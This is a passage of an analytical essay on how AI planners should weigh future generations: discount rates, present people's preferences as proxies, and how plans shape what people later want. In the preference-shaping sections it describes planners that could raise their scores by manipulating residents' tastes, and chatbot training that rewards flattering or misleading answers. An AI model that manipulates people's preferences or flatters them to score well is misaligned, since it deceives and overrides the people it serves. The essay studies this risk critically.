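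| Pure time preference per year | w after 100 years | Defend | Relocate | Patch | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.22 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 7.6 | Patch |
| 1% | 0.37 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 7.9 | Defend |
| 0.5% | 0.61 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.5 | Relocate |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 9.3 | Relocate |

Experts differ enough on the discount rate that any of the plans could come out best. Patch is best at 1.5%, a rate Nordhaus has often used. Defend is best at the economists' mean of 1.1%, and Relocate is best at the economists' median of 0.5% and at the philosophers' median.

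A software engineer might make this choice without knowing that it is a moral one. Stable-Baselines3, a popular library for reinforcement learning, uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step unless the developer changes it. With yearly steps, w is about 0.37 after a century, and the planner picks Defend. With one step every ten years, as in the Manhattan flood planner, w is 0.90 and the planner picks Relocate. With monthly steps, w is less than 0.00001 and the planner picks Patch. A designer who shortened the steps to make the simulation more realistic would also give less weight to everyone born later, unless they adjusted the factor to match.

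Disagreement among residents creates another problem. If half want a pure rate of 0% and half want 1.5%, averaging the rates gives 0.75%, which makes w about 0.47 and leads to Defend. Averaging the weights, 1 and 0.22, makes w about 0.61 and leads to Relocate. Both methods treat the two groups equally. Averaging the weights also produces a yearly rate that declines with distance, from about 0.7% for benefits ten years away to 0.5% for those a century away, because the impatient group's weight shrinks towards zero while the patient group's stays at 1. Klassen and colleagues cite a paper in which Silviu Pitis argues that combining people with different discount factors generally requires a reward that depends on past events as well as the current state. A standard planner like the one used for Copenhagen has no such reward.

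### Plans with no end date

A planner that stops counting on a fixed date can set its discount factor to 1, because it only adds up a finite number of scores. But the date acts as an extreme form of discounting. The Copenhagen planner gives some weight to residents in 2100 and none to residents in 2101.

Without an end date, the sum may be infinite. A welfare level of 2 in every generation and a level of 1 in every generation both give an infinite total, although the first is plainly better. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's framework, the discount factor γ also keeps the score finite. The highest possible score is the maximum satisfaction divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 times the maximum satisfaction when γ = 0.99 and 1,000 times when γ = 0.999. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

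Economists looking for rules that treat endless generations equally have found two modest requirements hard to combine. Under *equal treatment*, swapping the welfare levels of two generations makes a future neither better nor worse. Under the *Pareto* condition, a future is better if some generation gains and none loses. In 1965, Peter Diamond published a proof that no complete ranking of infinite futures can meet both conditions and be continuous, which roughly means that tiny changes in welfare never cause a sudden jump in the ranking.

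Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra went further in 2003, proving that no formula that gives each infinite future a numerical score can satisfy both equal treatment and the Pareto condition, even if small changes in a future can make its score jump. This result matters more for AI planners because most choose actions by comparing scores.

The proof works even if every life is either bad (0) or good (1). It lists all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assigns one to each generation. A cutoff such as 0.3 then defines a future in which only generations with fractions below 0.3 have good lives. If one more generation gets a good life, the Pareto condition requires a higher score. The two scores mark the ends of an interval on the number line.

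Raising the cutoff to 0.4 gives good lives to infinitely many more generations. Under equal treatment, it doesn't matter which generation got the single extra good life before, so we can assume it was one of these. The future with the higher cutoff is therefore better than both of the earlier futures, and its interval must lie entirely above theirs. Every possible cutoff needs its own separate interval, and every interval contains a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more real numbers to use as cutoffs than fractions, so the scores cannot exist.

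A ranking without scores can meet both conditions, but William Zame showed in 2007 that no one can explicitly describe a complete ranking of this kind, so nobody can program it. In 1960, Koopmans proved that some impatience follows from conditions such as continuity and a requirement that postponing two futures by the same amount should not change their order. His result gives pure time preference a mathematical defence, but only for someone who finds those conditions more compelling than equal treatment.

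Some alternatives to discounting cannot always rank two plans or identify a best one. The *overtaking criterion* ranks one future above another if its running total of welfare eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. It correctly ranks a level of 2 forever above a level of 1 forever, but it cannot rank two plans whose totals keep overtaking each other. Graciela Chichilnisky's 1996 criterion adds an ordinary discounted sum to a separate term for welfare in the very long run, so that neither the present nor the distant future can settle every choice alone. But it sometimes leaves a planner with no best plan. If the city can always gain a little by delaying its switch to a sustainable policy for one more year, then every switching date is worse than the next, yet never switching is worse than any of them.

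For a real city, a better response may be to accept that its future is probably finite. With a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the expected length of the future is about 1,000 years. If yearly welfare has an upper limit, the expected total is then finite even without pure time preference. The planner still needs a defensible estimate of the extinction risk, which could imply a much lower discount rate than most people's impatience would.

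### The rates governments use

Until October 2026, the UK's HM Treasury used discount rates of 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. From 2018, its calculations covered at most 125 years. In their June 2026 review, Freeman and Groom recommended 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. They attribute the decline in rates to uncertainty about whether future growth will be persistently lower.

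The government announced a cut in the main rate to 3% in September. Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the Treasury wanted to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing". According to the University of York (2026), the chancellor confirmed the cut in the October Budget, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The government also promised to review the rate every five years.

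US guidance has moved toward higher discount rates. In 2023, the Biden administration set a main discount rate of 2% for analysing regulations. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the White House budget office to restore the 2003 guidance, which tells agencies to use both 3% and 7%. That guidance also lets agencies add a calculation at a lower positive rate when a rule has important effects across generations. Nesje and colleagues report that, in a model used by the first Trump administration, raising the rate from 3% to 7% reduced the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide by a factor of seven.

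| Rates | Present value of a benefit of 1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|
| UK before October 2026 (3.5%, falling to 2.5%) | 51,000 |
| Freeman and Groom's recommendation (3%, falling to 2.25%) | 78,000 |
| Economists' median recommendation (2%) | 138,000 |
| US lower rate (3%) | 52,000 |
| US higher rate (7%) | 1,200 |

Freeman and Groom recommend much lower discount rates for projects, such as pandemic preparation, that protect society from its worst disasters. These rates would start at 1.5% and fall to 0.75%, making the same benefit worth about 340,000. If a sea wall qualified, its later benefits would count for more than four times as much as under their standard schedule.

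They also recommend publishing the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year of projects that affect several generations, so that people can debate fairness separately. An AI planner could easily do this, which would let a city council see how much its choice depends on the discount rate.

Official discount rates are meant for money, and a designer should not copy them into a planner that scores welfare. With a rate of 3%, the planner would give people living in 100 years a weight of about 0.05 and choose Patch. With Freeman and Groom's figure for pure time preference, 0.5%, it would give them a weight of 0.61 and choose Relocate.

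## Can present people's preferences stand in for those of future people?

A planner that has decided how much weight to give people in 2126 still needs to know what they will want. Its only evidence comes from people who have already lived, so it has to rely on proxy preferences. There are four main kinds.

| Proxy | Question for the planner | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes for the future | What do present people want life to be like in 2126? | Present people's judgements of a world they will never live in |
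| Projected self-interest | What do present people want for themselves, and what would provide it in 2126? | Surveys or records of behaviour, plus a forecast of future conditions |
| Forecast preferences | What will people in 2126 want? | A theory of how wants change over generations |
| Informed preferences | What would present people want if they knew more and had thought longer? | A model of how new facts and arguments would change each person's mind |

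A person's preferences for her own life can differ from her preferences for future people, from what those people will want, and from what she would want if she were better informed. For example, one resident of the coastal city loves her seafront flat and wants to stay in it, but she would rather nobody had to live there in 2126. People in 2126 may not care about sea views. And if she saw a good flood map, she might want to leave next year.

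Planners mostly use projected self-interest, because the data already exist. The Copenhagen planner, for example, used a present-day travel survey to estimate trips in 2095.

### Scoring imagined futures

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard describes a detailed way to use people's wishes for the future. Software companions each talk with one person, while a separate program that cannot act in the world learns to model those people and their surroundings. Another program makes the plans. For each future it considers, it has a simulated copy of every living person look around and score that future from 0 to 1. Simulated parents or guardians answer for young children. Hibbard uses copies because there are too many possible futures for real people to score.

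If N people are alive when the planner starts and u₁, u₂ and so on are their scores, the value of a future is

[f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(u_N)] / N

The function f rises faster at low scores than at high ones, but Hibbard leaves its exact shape open. If f is the square root, raising one person's score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds more than twice as much as raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9. This helps people who are dissatisfied with a plan, but only if they are alive to score it. If a future is miserable for its inhabitants but looks pleasant to present people, f does not help the inhabitants.

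The copies keep the values people have today, even when they look at a future a century away. Otherwise, the system could raise its score by making people easier to please. But fixed values go out of date, and Hibbard asks whether we would want to live under the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore has the system relearn people's values regularly, and suggests that those already on the list could decide by consensus who joins it.

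Updating works well for a bus timetable, which the city can change every year, but it helps much less with a sea wall. When Hibbard's system compares Defend with Patch, it scores the whole century using the values of people alive in 2026. Residents born in 2060 would join the list later, but by then the wall would already be standing or people would already be leaving the city.

### What people would want if they knew more

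Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instructions without giving him what he wants. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) used this example to introduce a proposal for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where these wishes agreed.

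Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. *Spread* means a person's wishes could develop in several directions. *Muddle* means the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. As these increase, the system should become reluctant to push people towards a particular future, though it should still listen to warnings. If humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the system should leave the options open.

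The procedure starts from people alive now. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes the goal as doing what "currently existing humans" would want under better conditions. Future people count indirectly, because the system should count descendants' different values if existing people would, on reflection, want it to. The proposal is partly meant to give people who disagree about morality a procedure they can agree on in advance, which only living people can do.

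This proposal makes future people depend on the goodwill of present people as they would be if they knew everything relevant. If the coastal city's residents still preferred Patch after learning all this, people born later would have no vote against it. Supporters may expect better-informed people to be more generous, which seems plausible, but no one has been able to check.

Someone also has to decide which arguments the extrapolated people hear. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped our values for reasons unrelated to whether those values are correct. Some philosophers think this undermines egoism but leaves universal benevolence intact. A resident who accepted the argument against egoism might stop supporting Patch on the grounds that it benefits her. A more sweeping version might make her doubt all her values,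 which would leave the system with little to extrapolate. Philosophers disagree sharply about these arguments, so deciding whether to include them is a moral choice.

According to Arbital, the full proposal is far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. A city could still use a modest version by showing residents flood maps and costs before asking what they want. Yudkowsky advises people helping a friend not to extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and the same limit seems sensible for a city council.

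### Three choices that come before learning

In *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum argues against relying on a sufficiently capable system to work out for itself whose preferences to use. Baum thinks designers must decide at the start whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). Dale and Saad cite the paper as a critical overview of methods that combine people's views.

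The system cannot learn who should count just by asking people, because someone must first decide whom to ask. In Hibbard's proposal, the designers write the first list of people, who can then add others. Yudkowsky lets the extrapolation procedure rewrite itself, but it starts from the wishes of existing humans.

Each choice can change the plan for the coastal city. If only people alive now have standing and the planner measures what they want for themselves, Patch wins because it gives them a welfare level of 7. If the planner instead measures what they want for the city in 2126, many might choose Defend. If 60% slightly prefer Defend and 40% strongly prefer Patch, Defend wins a majority vote, but Patch could win if the planner adds up the strength of preferences. Yudkowsky's proposal is closer to adding up strength, since it allows a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity to offset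 a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

### Do people provide for the next generation?

Present people's wishes are a useful proxy only if present people care enough about later people to give something up for them. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested whether people do this, using an experiment called the intergenerational goods game.

Five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, which are worth money. Each player takes between 0 and 20 units. If the generation takes 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next one. If it takes more, the pool stays empty and every later generation gets nothing. Each generation has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Players who take less never gain from it themselves.

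When players decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. The pools still ran out quickly. Of the 18 that continued to a second generation, only 4 had refilled. Two were still full for the third generation and none for the fourth.

The researchers then had each player propose an amount and gave everyone the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

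Voting worked partly because it needed only a majority of players to cooperate. Without a vote, if four players take 10 units and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. With 68% of players cooperating and groups formed at random, all five members cooperate only about 15% of the time, but at least three do so about 81% of the time. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88%, perhaps because players no longer had to worry that others would waste their sacrifice. At that rate, about 99% of groups have a cooperative majority.

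Voting rarely preserved the pool unless it bound everyone. In another version, three players followed a vote among themselves while the other two took as much as they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate many more groups. Only 1.5% of pools in this version lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five players.

In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) lowered the limit to 40 units and told some players only that it was between 30 and 50. Groups facing this uncertainty refilled the pool 23% of the time without voting and 85% of the time with it. When players knew the limit, the figures were 17% and 88%. The sample was only 83 group decisions across all four conditions, but the effect of voting was very large. Punishment seems to be less effective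 than voting. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) used a similar game and found that letting players punish members of their own generation was only partly successful.

Self-interest still affects how much people leave for the future. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50% chance of passing the resource on to themselves. These players generally left more, although the effect disappeared when the researchers played a recording of people chatting. Real residents have no chance of living in the city in 2126, so what they would save for their own old age is likely to overstate what they would save for strangers.

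The game suggests that, for an AI planner, how people express their preferences matters as much as whose preferences the planner uses. If the planner learned from individual behaviour, its data would show depleted pools, and it might conclude that people care little about the future. Data from binding votes in the same population would show nearly the opposite.

The game tests willingness to help but not knowledge of what would help. Players knew that later players would want money and that there would be exactly five of them. They also played for small sums, with a maximum bonus of $1 in the 2023 experiment. A sea wall costs residents much more, and they cannot be nearly as sure what their successors will want.

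### Guessing what someone else wants

Medical studies give a rough idea of how well people predict each other's preferences. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and a relative or other surrogate tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%, in studies that asked about treatment in states of cognitive impairment, such as permanent confusion.

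People also tend to overestimate how well they know another person's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over who had a partner. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well, but only 35% to 81% gave the right answer, depending on the question. On 11 questions about what mattered to their partner, they gave the partner's exact answer to an average of 5.1, but correctly judged whether something was important or unimportant on 8.6.

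Surrogates can predict patients' choices accurately simply because nearly everyone wants the same thing. A study of imagined strokes, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96% of their answers correctly. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who knew nothing about them and always guessed the drug would have been right 97.5% of the time.

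Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule drawn from American surveys. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On the same cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates who knew the patients were right 78.4% of the time.

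An AI system can represent someone well if that person is available to teach it, but people who do not yet exist cannot teach a planner today. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) had 15 people train a language model to decide on their behalf whether doctors should try to restart their heart. The participants agreed with the model 86.7% of the time.

These results are discouraging for attempts to guess future people's detailed wishes, since a wife who has lived with her husband for forty years knows far more about him than anyone knows about a resident of 2126. But a city planner has an easier task in one respect, because it only needs to know roughly how many residents will want a garden and how many a balcony, not which ones. Survey-based rules can be good at estimating those numbers, but no one can survey the people of 2126.

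### Answers that change within days

Even a perfect record of present people's views might soon be out of date. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imagined patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many children they had, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over a period of up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that were repeated across sessions in a different order and layout.

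On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when the choice was harder. AI models' predictions had error rates 5–16 percentage points higher for unstable respondents than for those whose answers and apparent reasoning were both stable.

Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone why people changed. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which could mean they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. A planner should probably ignore the change if they were tired, and use the later answers if they had thought it through.

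The distinction between random noise and lasting changes of mind matters much more over a century. Noise need not grow with time, and averaging many people's answers will remove much of it, but lasting changes can add up. Suppose that each year 1% of the people on each side of a yes-or-no question switch to the other side, for whatever reason. After 100 years, about 43% would hold a different view from the one they started with, even if they all lived that long. Two weeks of data cannot show the real yearly rate, though Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. In a real city, the people who answered the first survey will also have died by then, and their successors will have grown up with different schools, jobs and neighbours.

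Forecast preferences are meant to allow for such changes, but the forecast would depend on the plan, because a plan can shape what people come to want. Arbital also objects to asking what people will think in a thousand years, because their views may have changed for the worse. For example, the likelihood that people in 2126 will tolerate a cruel government is a poor reason to set one up.

### Sewers and covenants

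The best defence of proxies is that people's basic needs change little. People in 2126 will almost certainly need clean water, food, shelter and protection from disease, as people did in 1926. The medical studies give this some indirect support, since a rule based on what most people want did as well as relatives. A planner also has nothing better to observe. If it ignores evidence from present people, it will still choose a plan, but with even less idea of how that plan will affect anyone.

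But past majorities held many views that most people now reject. Hibbard points out that slavery lasted for most of a century after the US constitution set up a democracy. Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that an AI system aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. In the 1920s, white homeowners in many American cities signed covenants to keep Black families from buying houses on their streets. A planner that projected their wishes forward would have designed segregated districts for 2026, and more accurate surveys would have helped it do so.

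Of the four proxies, informed preferences best answer this objection, because many old prejudices relied on false beliefs. Some of the homeowners might have changed their minds if they had learned that their beliefs about race were false, but others might have cared only about keeping their neighbourhood as it was. Nobody in 1926 could have tested this, and present people may have equally bad views that they do not recognise as bad.

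But the Victorians who built London's main sewers in the 1860s also held many views that Londoners now reject, and the sewers still serve the city. Later residents benefited from a lower risk of cholera even if they disagreed with the builders about empire or women's votes. The objection is much weaker against plans that protect basic needs than against plans that impose a particular way of life.

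The case against relying on present people's preferences is weaker when later people can change the plan. If present residents want tennis courts, the city can build them, because people in 2070 can dig them up. The city should be more careful about selling the only land it could later use to raise the sea wall. Yudkowsky's rule of trusting warnings more than positive instructions fits this case. Present people's fear of contaminated drinking water is a good reason to keep chemical stores off the flood plain, but their taste in architecture is a poor reason to forbid their great-grandchildren from building in other styles.

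In the three-plan example, proxies can help with much of the engineering. They support building a wall high enough to keep homes dry under Defend and providing enough clean water for 2 million people under Relocate. They do not show whether 2 million later lives at welfare level 4 are better than 1 million at level 6. Both populations would need dry homes and clean water, so the city can't use those needs to decide how many people there should be.

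## What if the plan shapes what future people want?

Suppose a growing town has to choose between a tram network and a ring road. If it builds the road, shops will move to the edge of town, the buses will lose passengers and, within a generation, most people will need a car to buy food. Children who grow up there will learn to drive at 17 and enjoy it. A survey in 2066 might find that they are very satisfied with the roads and would hate waiting for a tram.

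An AI planner that maximises satisfaction in 2066 may choose the ring road for this reason. It could change people's tastes without being programmed to, because producing people who are easy to satisfy is one way to raise its score. This is a form of *preference shaping*, a plan's effect on what the people living with it come to want. The score could also rise if the town attracts keen drivers while everyone else moves away. Klassen and colleagues note that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI system an incentive to manipulate a group.

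Even a small effect can decide which plan the planner chooses. In the three-plan example, Defend and Patch tied when the planner averaged welfare without discounting. Suppose it measures welfare by asking people how satisfied they are. If later residents of the shrinking city get used to floods and rate their lives at 5.1 instead of 5, the planner chooses Patch.

### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox who cannot reach some ripe grapes declares that they are too green. Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. The fox thinks the grapes are too green only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is a poor reason to keep them from him. If only satisfaction counted, that opinion would mean that keeping the grapes from him did him no harm.

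Martha Nussbaum's *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* endorses Amartya Sen's argument that women often adjust their preferences to their second-class status. A government that asks such women how satisfied they are may therefore miss much of the injustice, and its policies will favour the status quo. Elster objects instead that people do not form these adaptive preferences autonomously. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* reports that few writers conclude such preferences should count for nothing.

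The drivers of 2066 differ from the fox because they never wanted a tram. Children in a tram town would also adapt to what they had, so a planner that discarded every preference its plan had helped to form would have few left to consider.

The planner could, however, ask people about options they lack. Some philosophers argue that many deprived people do not prefer their lives to better ones and are only making the best of their options. Someone who drives to work in a town without buses may prefer driving to losing her job, but that does not show that she prefers it to a tram. The planner could include a tram in its survey, although people may find it hard to judge one they have never ridden.

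### When the reward function changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add preference shaping to the standard model of planning. An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. Their version has a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both the state of the world, s, and the person, θ. The model gives the probability of each result as

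T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

For the town, s′ might be a finished ring road and θ′ a population that likes driving. The model describes one person, but Carroll and colleagues think it could easily be adapted to the changing preferences of a whole society.

If one policy is best according to every θ that could arise, the planner can simply follow it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which preferences to use. There are three obvious candidates:

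- *Initial reward* scores every step using people's preferences at the start.
- *Final reward* scores every step using their preferences at the end.
- *Real-time reward* scores each step using the preferences people have at that step.

These can recommend three different plans. Suppose the town plans for two stages of 20 years each and has a third option, *mixed streets*, with buses, cycle lanes and a few new roads. Residents in the first stage have the town's original preferences, but by the second stage residents have preferences formed by the plan. The scores are invented.

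| Plan | Score per stage, original preferences | Score per stage, later preferences | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trams | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed streets | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Ring road | 1 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 16 |

Initial reward is highest for trams, real-time reward for mixed streets and final reward for the ring road. Under final reward, the ring road scores 8 points for each stage, although the people who lived through the first stage would have given it 1.

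With a longer horizon of five stages, real-time reward also favours the ring road, by 33 points to 32 for mixed streets, because four generations of contented drivers outweigh one unhappy generation. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If people's average reward after the change can be higher than any they could get without it, real-time reward will favour changing them once the horizon is long enough. This is a problem for a planner that looks a century ahead, but a planner with a short horizon may miss the later costs of its influence.

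### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either risks undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

| Objective | Preferences it uses | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Final reward | Those at the end | Gives the system a free hand to change people |
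| Real-time reward | Those at each step | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have had without the system | Cannot aim for better preferences, and may still influence people |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each step, but only if they develop as they would have without the system | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Ignores later harm and can still influence people |
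| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | All that could arise, each of which must rate the plan at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only plan that passes |

Initial reward gives the planner no credit for making people easier to please, but it can entrench the preferences they already have. If the town already loved cars in 2026, the planner would keep building roads and discourage people from changing their minds. Initial reward can also push people into lives they will dislike. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system using his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one.

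AI systems already use rough versions of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that maximise clicks over time to real-time reward, and the usual training of chatbots to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. A town planner trained on residents' ratings of finished projects would have a similar incentive to build the ring road.

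More data about preferences would not settle which objective is right. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want now but would want more of once he believed them. In another, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired, which she doesn't want now but would favour once energised. The two cases have exactly the same numbers, so an objective that uses only the numbers has to treat them alike, yet many people would object to the first system and welcome the second.

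Three of the eight objectives also compare a plan with what would happen if the system did nothing. This comparison makes some sense for a chatbot, which a person can switch off. But a town shapes what its children want even if it builds nothing, so it is unclear which preferences would count as natural.

*Constructive Alignment* responds to this work by treating influence as normal and trying to limit it. It objects that a rule requiring unambiguous desirability would probably lead to inaction in many real situations. It proposes five limits instead. A system should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper values. People should approve of the outcome when they look back. The system should not shift their preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline, and should not make their factual beliefs less accurate. When the system is unsure what people want, it should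 protect their ability to shape their own future.

The rule about factual beliefs seems the most useful for a city. A plan should not depend on residents underestimating the chance that a sea wall will fail. The test of later approval is less useful because it relies on people's final preferences, and the town's drivers would approve of the ring road. The limit on shifting preferences needs a baseline, and the paper admits that comparing a plan with doing nothing is inadequate when existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence.

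Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, would judge AI systems by whether people keep the capacity to form, contest and revise their aims. Ji mainly discusses decisions such as choosing a career, and observes that people may end up satisfied with a life they drifted into. A town's residents may likewise end up satisfied with a way of life that the town drifted into, so the drivers' satisfaction would not show that anyone had properly considered the alternatives.

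### Choosing for a changed self

People face a smaller version of this problem in their own lives. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Aneri, who can become either a police officer or a conservation officer. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But police training would probably lead her to value conformity more, and the police job would then suit her slightly better than the conservation job would suit her now.

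Pettigrew argues that Aneri should treat her past, present and future selves as a group and use a weighted average of their utilities. The town could similarly average its residents' original and later preferences. On the figures above, it would choose trams if the original preferences had more than two-thirds of the weight, the ring road if they had less than a quarter, and mixed streets in between. The difficulty is choosing the weights, which is the subject of the second part of Pettigrew's book.

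The problem is even harder when a decision shapes what someone else will want. Aneri will live with the good and bad effects of her decision, and she can leave the police if she regrets it. Most people also think she has some authority over her own future. Present residents do not have the same authority over people born in 2060, who will have no chance to reject the town's road layout before they are born into it.

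Later approval is a weak justification for changing what someone wants, even when that person already exists. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses a test that allows a government to nudge people towards a choice if they would be glad of the nudge afterwards. Suppose a government nudges someone who does not want children into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad he was nudged, so the nudge passes the test, but it still seems wrong. Pettigrew argues that requiring approval both before and after the nudge does not fix the test.

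Future people cannot take that test, because they have no preferences before the plan. They may also be glad of the plan afterwards because they and their children would not exist without it. Pettigrew describes a similar case. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of an aggressive cancer around the age of 40. If she waited three months, she would have a different child without that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and be glad she didn't wait, but this is a bad reason to conceive now.

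### Why people want what they want

Some researchers think AI developers should rely less on preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges four common assumptions. The two about rationality are that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. The two about alignment are that serving one person means satisfying her preferences and that serving many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

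Some argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, and cannot always weigh those values on a single scale. Suppose a resident prefers driving because it lets her visit her mother. A planner that records only the preference will build a road, but one that records the reason could consider a tram that stops outside her mother's house. The reason is also more likely than the preference to apply in 2126, because people will probably still want to visit their parents.

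Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles and are negotiated by everyone with a stake. People already hold civil engineers to such standards, expecting them to build a safe bridge even if the client would settle for less. Future people cannot join the negotiation, so the standards have to protect them without their input.

### Needs, capabilities and primary goods

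Four well-known standards depend less on what people happen to want. A planner could measure each, although the thresholds here are only examples.

| Standard | What it protects | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Basic needs | Things almost everyone needs in order to live decently | Every home has 50 litres of safe water per person per day |
| Capabilities | What people are actually able to do and be | Everyone, including wheelchair users and people without cars, can reach safe ground within an hour of a flood warning |
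| Primary goods | Means that are useful for almost any plan of life, such as rights, opportunities and income | A household in the poorest fifth can rent a sound home for 30% of its income |
| Brundtland formula | Present needs, and future people's ability to meet theirs | The city takes no more groundwater each year than rain replaces |

All four can be accused of *paternalism*, which means overriding people's judgement for their own good. A resident of 2126 might prefer to have less water and pay less for it. Defenders of *basic needs* can reply that she can still use less water if a reservoir is built, but can't choose to use more if it isn't. This reply works well for water, though she may still have to help pay for the reservoir.

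A plan can also change what people need. In a town built around the ring road, a car is close to a basic need, because people cannot get to work without one. A planner that counted cars as needs would have a reason to build more roads. It should count what people use cars for, such as reaching a job, a school or a doctor.

Sen and Nussbaum's *capabilities* approach does this directly. Sen's best-known example is a wheelchair user, who needs more resources than other people to get around equally well. Nussbaum adds that the main obstacle is a lack of ramps and accessible buses, which a city can fix. The test would also reveal the ring road's main problem, that children and people who cannot drive might be stranded even if the town's many drivers are satisfied.

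Nussbaum criticises Sen for not saying which capabilities matter most or how much of each a just society must provide. She wants a definite list, even if people later revise it, and a planner would need one too. The list should include things a city can give everyone, such as access to clean water and a clinic, rather than health itself, which depends partly on luck.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by making capability the political goal, rather than what people do with it. A city that provides an evacuation route does not force anyone to leave. She concedes that this avoids the problem only to some extent, because her approach assumes an ideal of critical reasoning that many people do not follow in practice. Adaptive preferences can also affect the choice of capabilities. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*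 points out that the approach sometimes reduces to satisfying desires. If the town polled drivers in 2066 to choose its list of capabilities, the list might omit the ability to get around without a car.

John Rawls's *primary goods* leave more to the individual. A planner can give later residents rights, opportunities and income without deciding how they should live. Someone who wants a simple life does not have to spend all her income, so this approach is less open to the charge of paternalism. But equal incomes do not give a wheelchair user and a cyclist equal access to a hospital at the top of a flight of steps. Nussbaum also objects that when Rawls compares people's positions by income and wealth alone, he misses that a group can be fairly well off and still lack the social conditions for self-respect.

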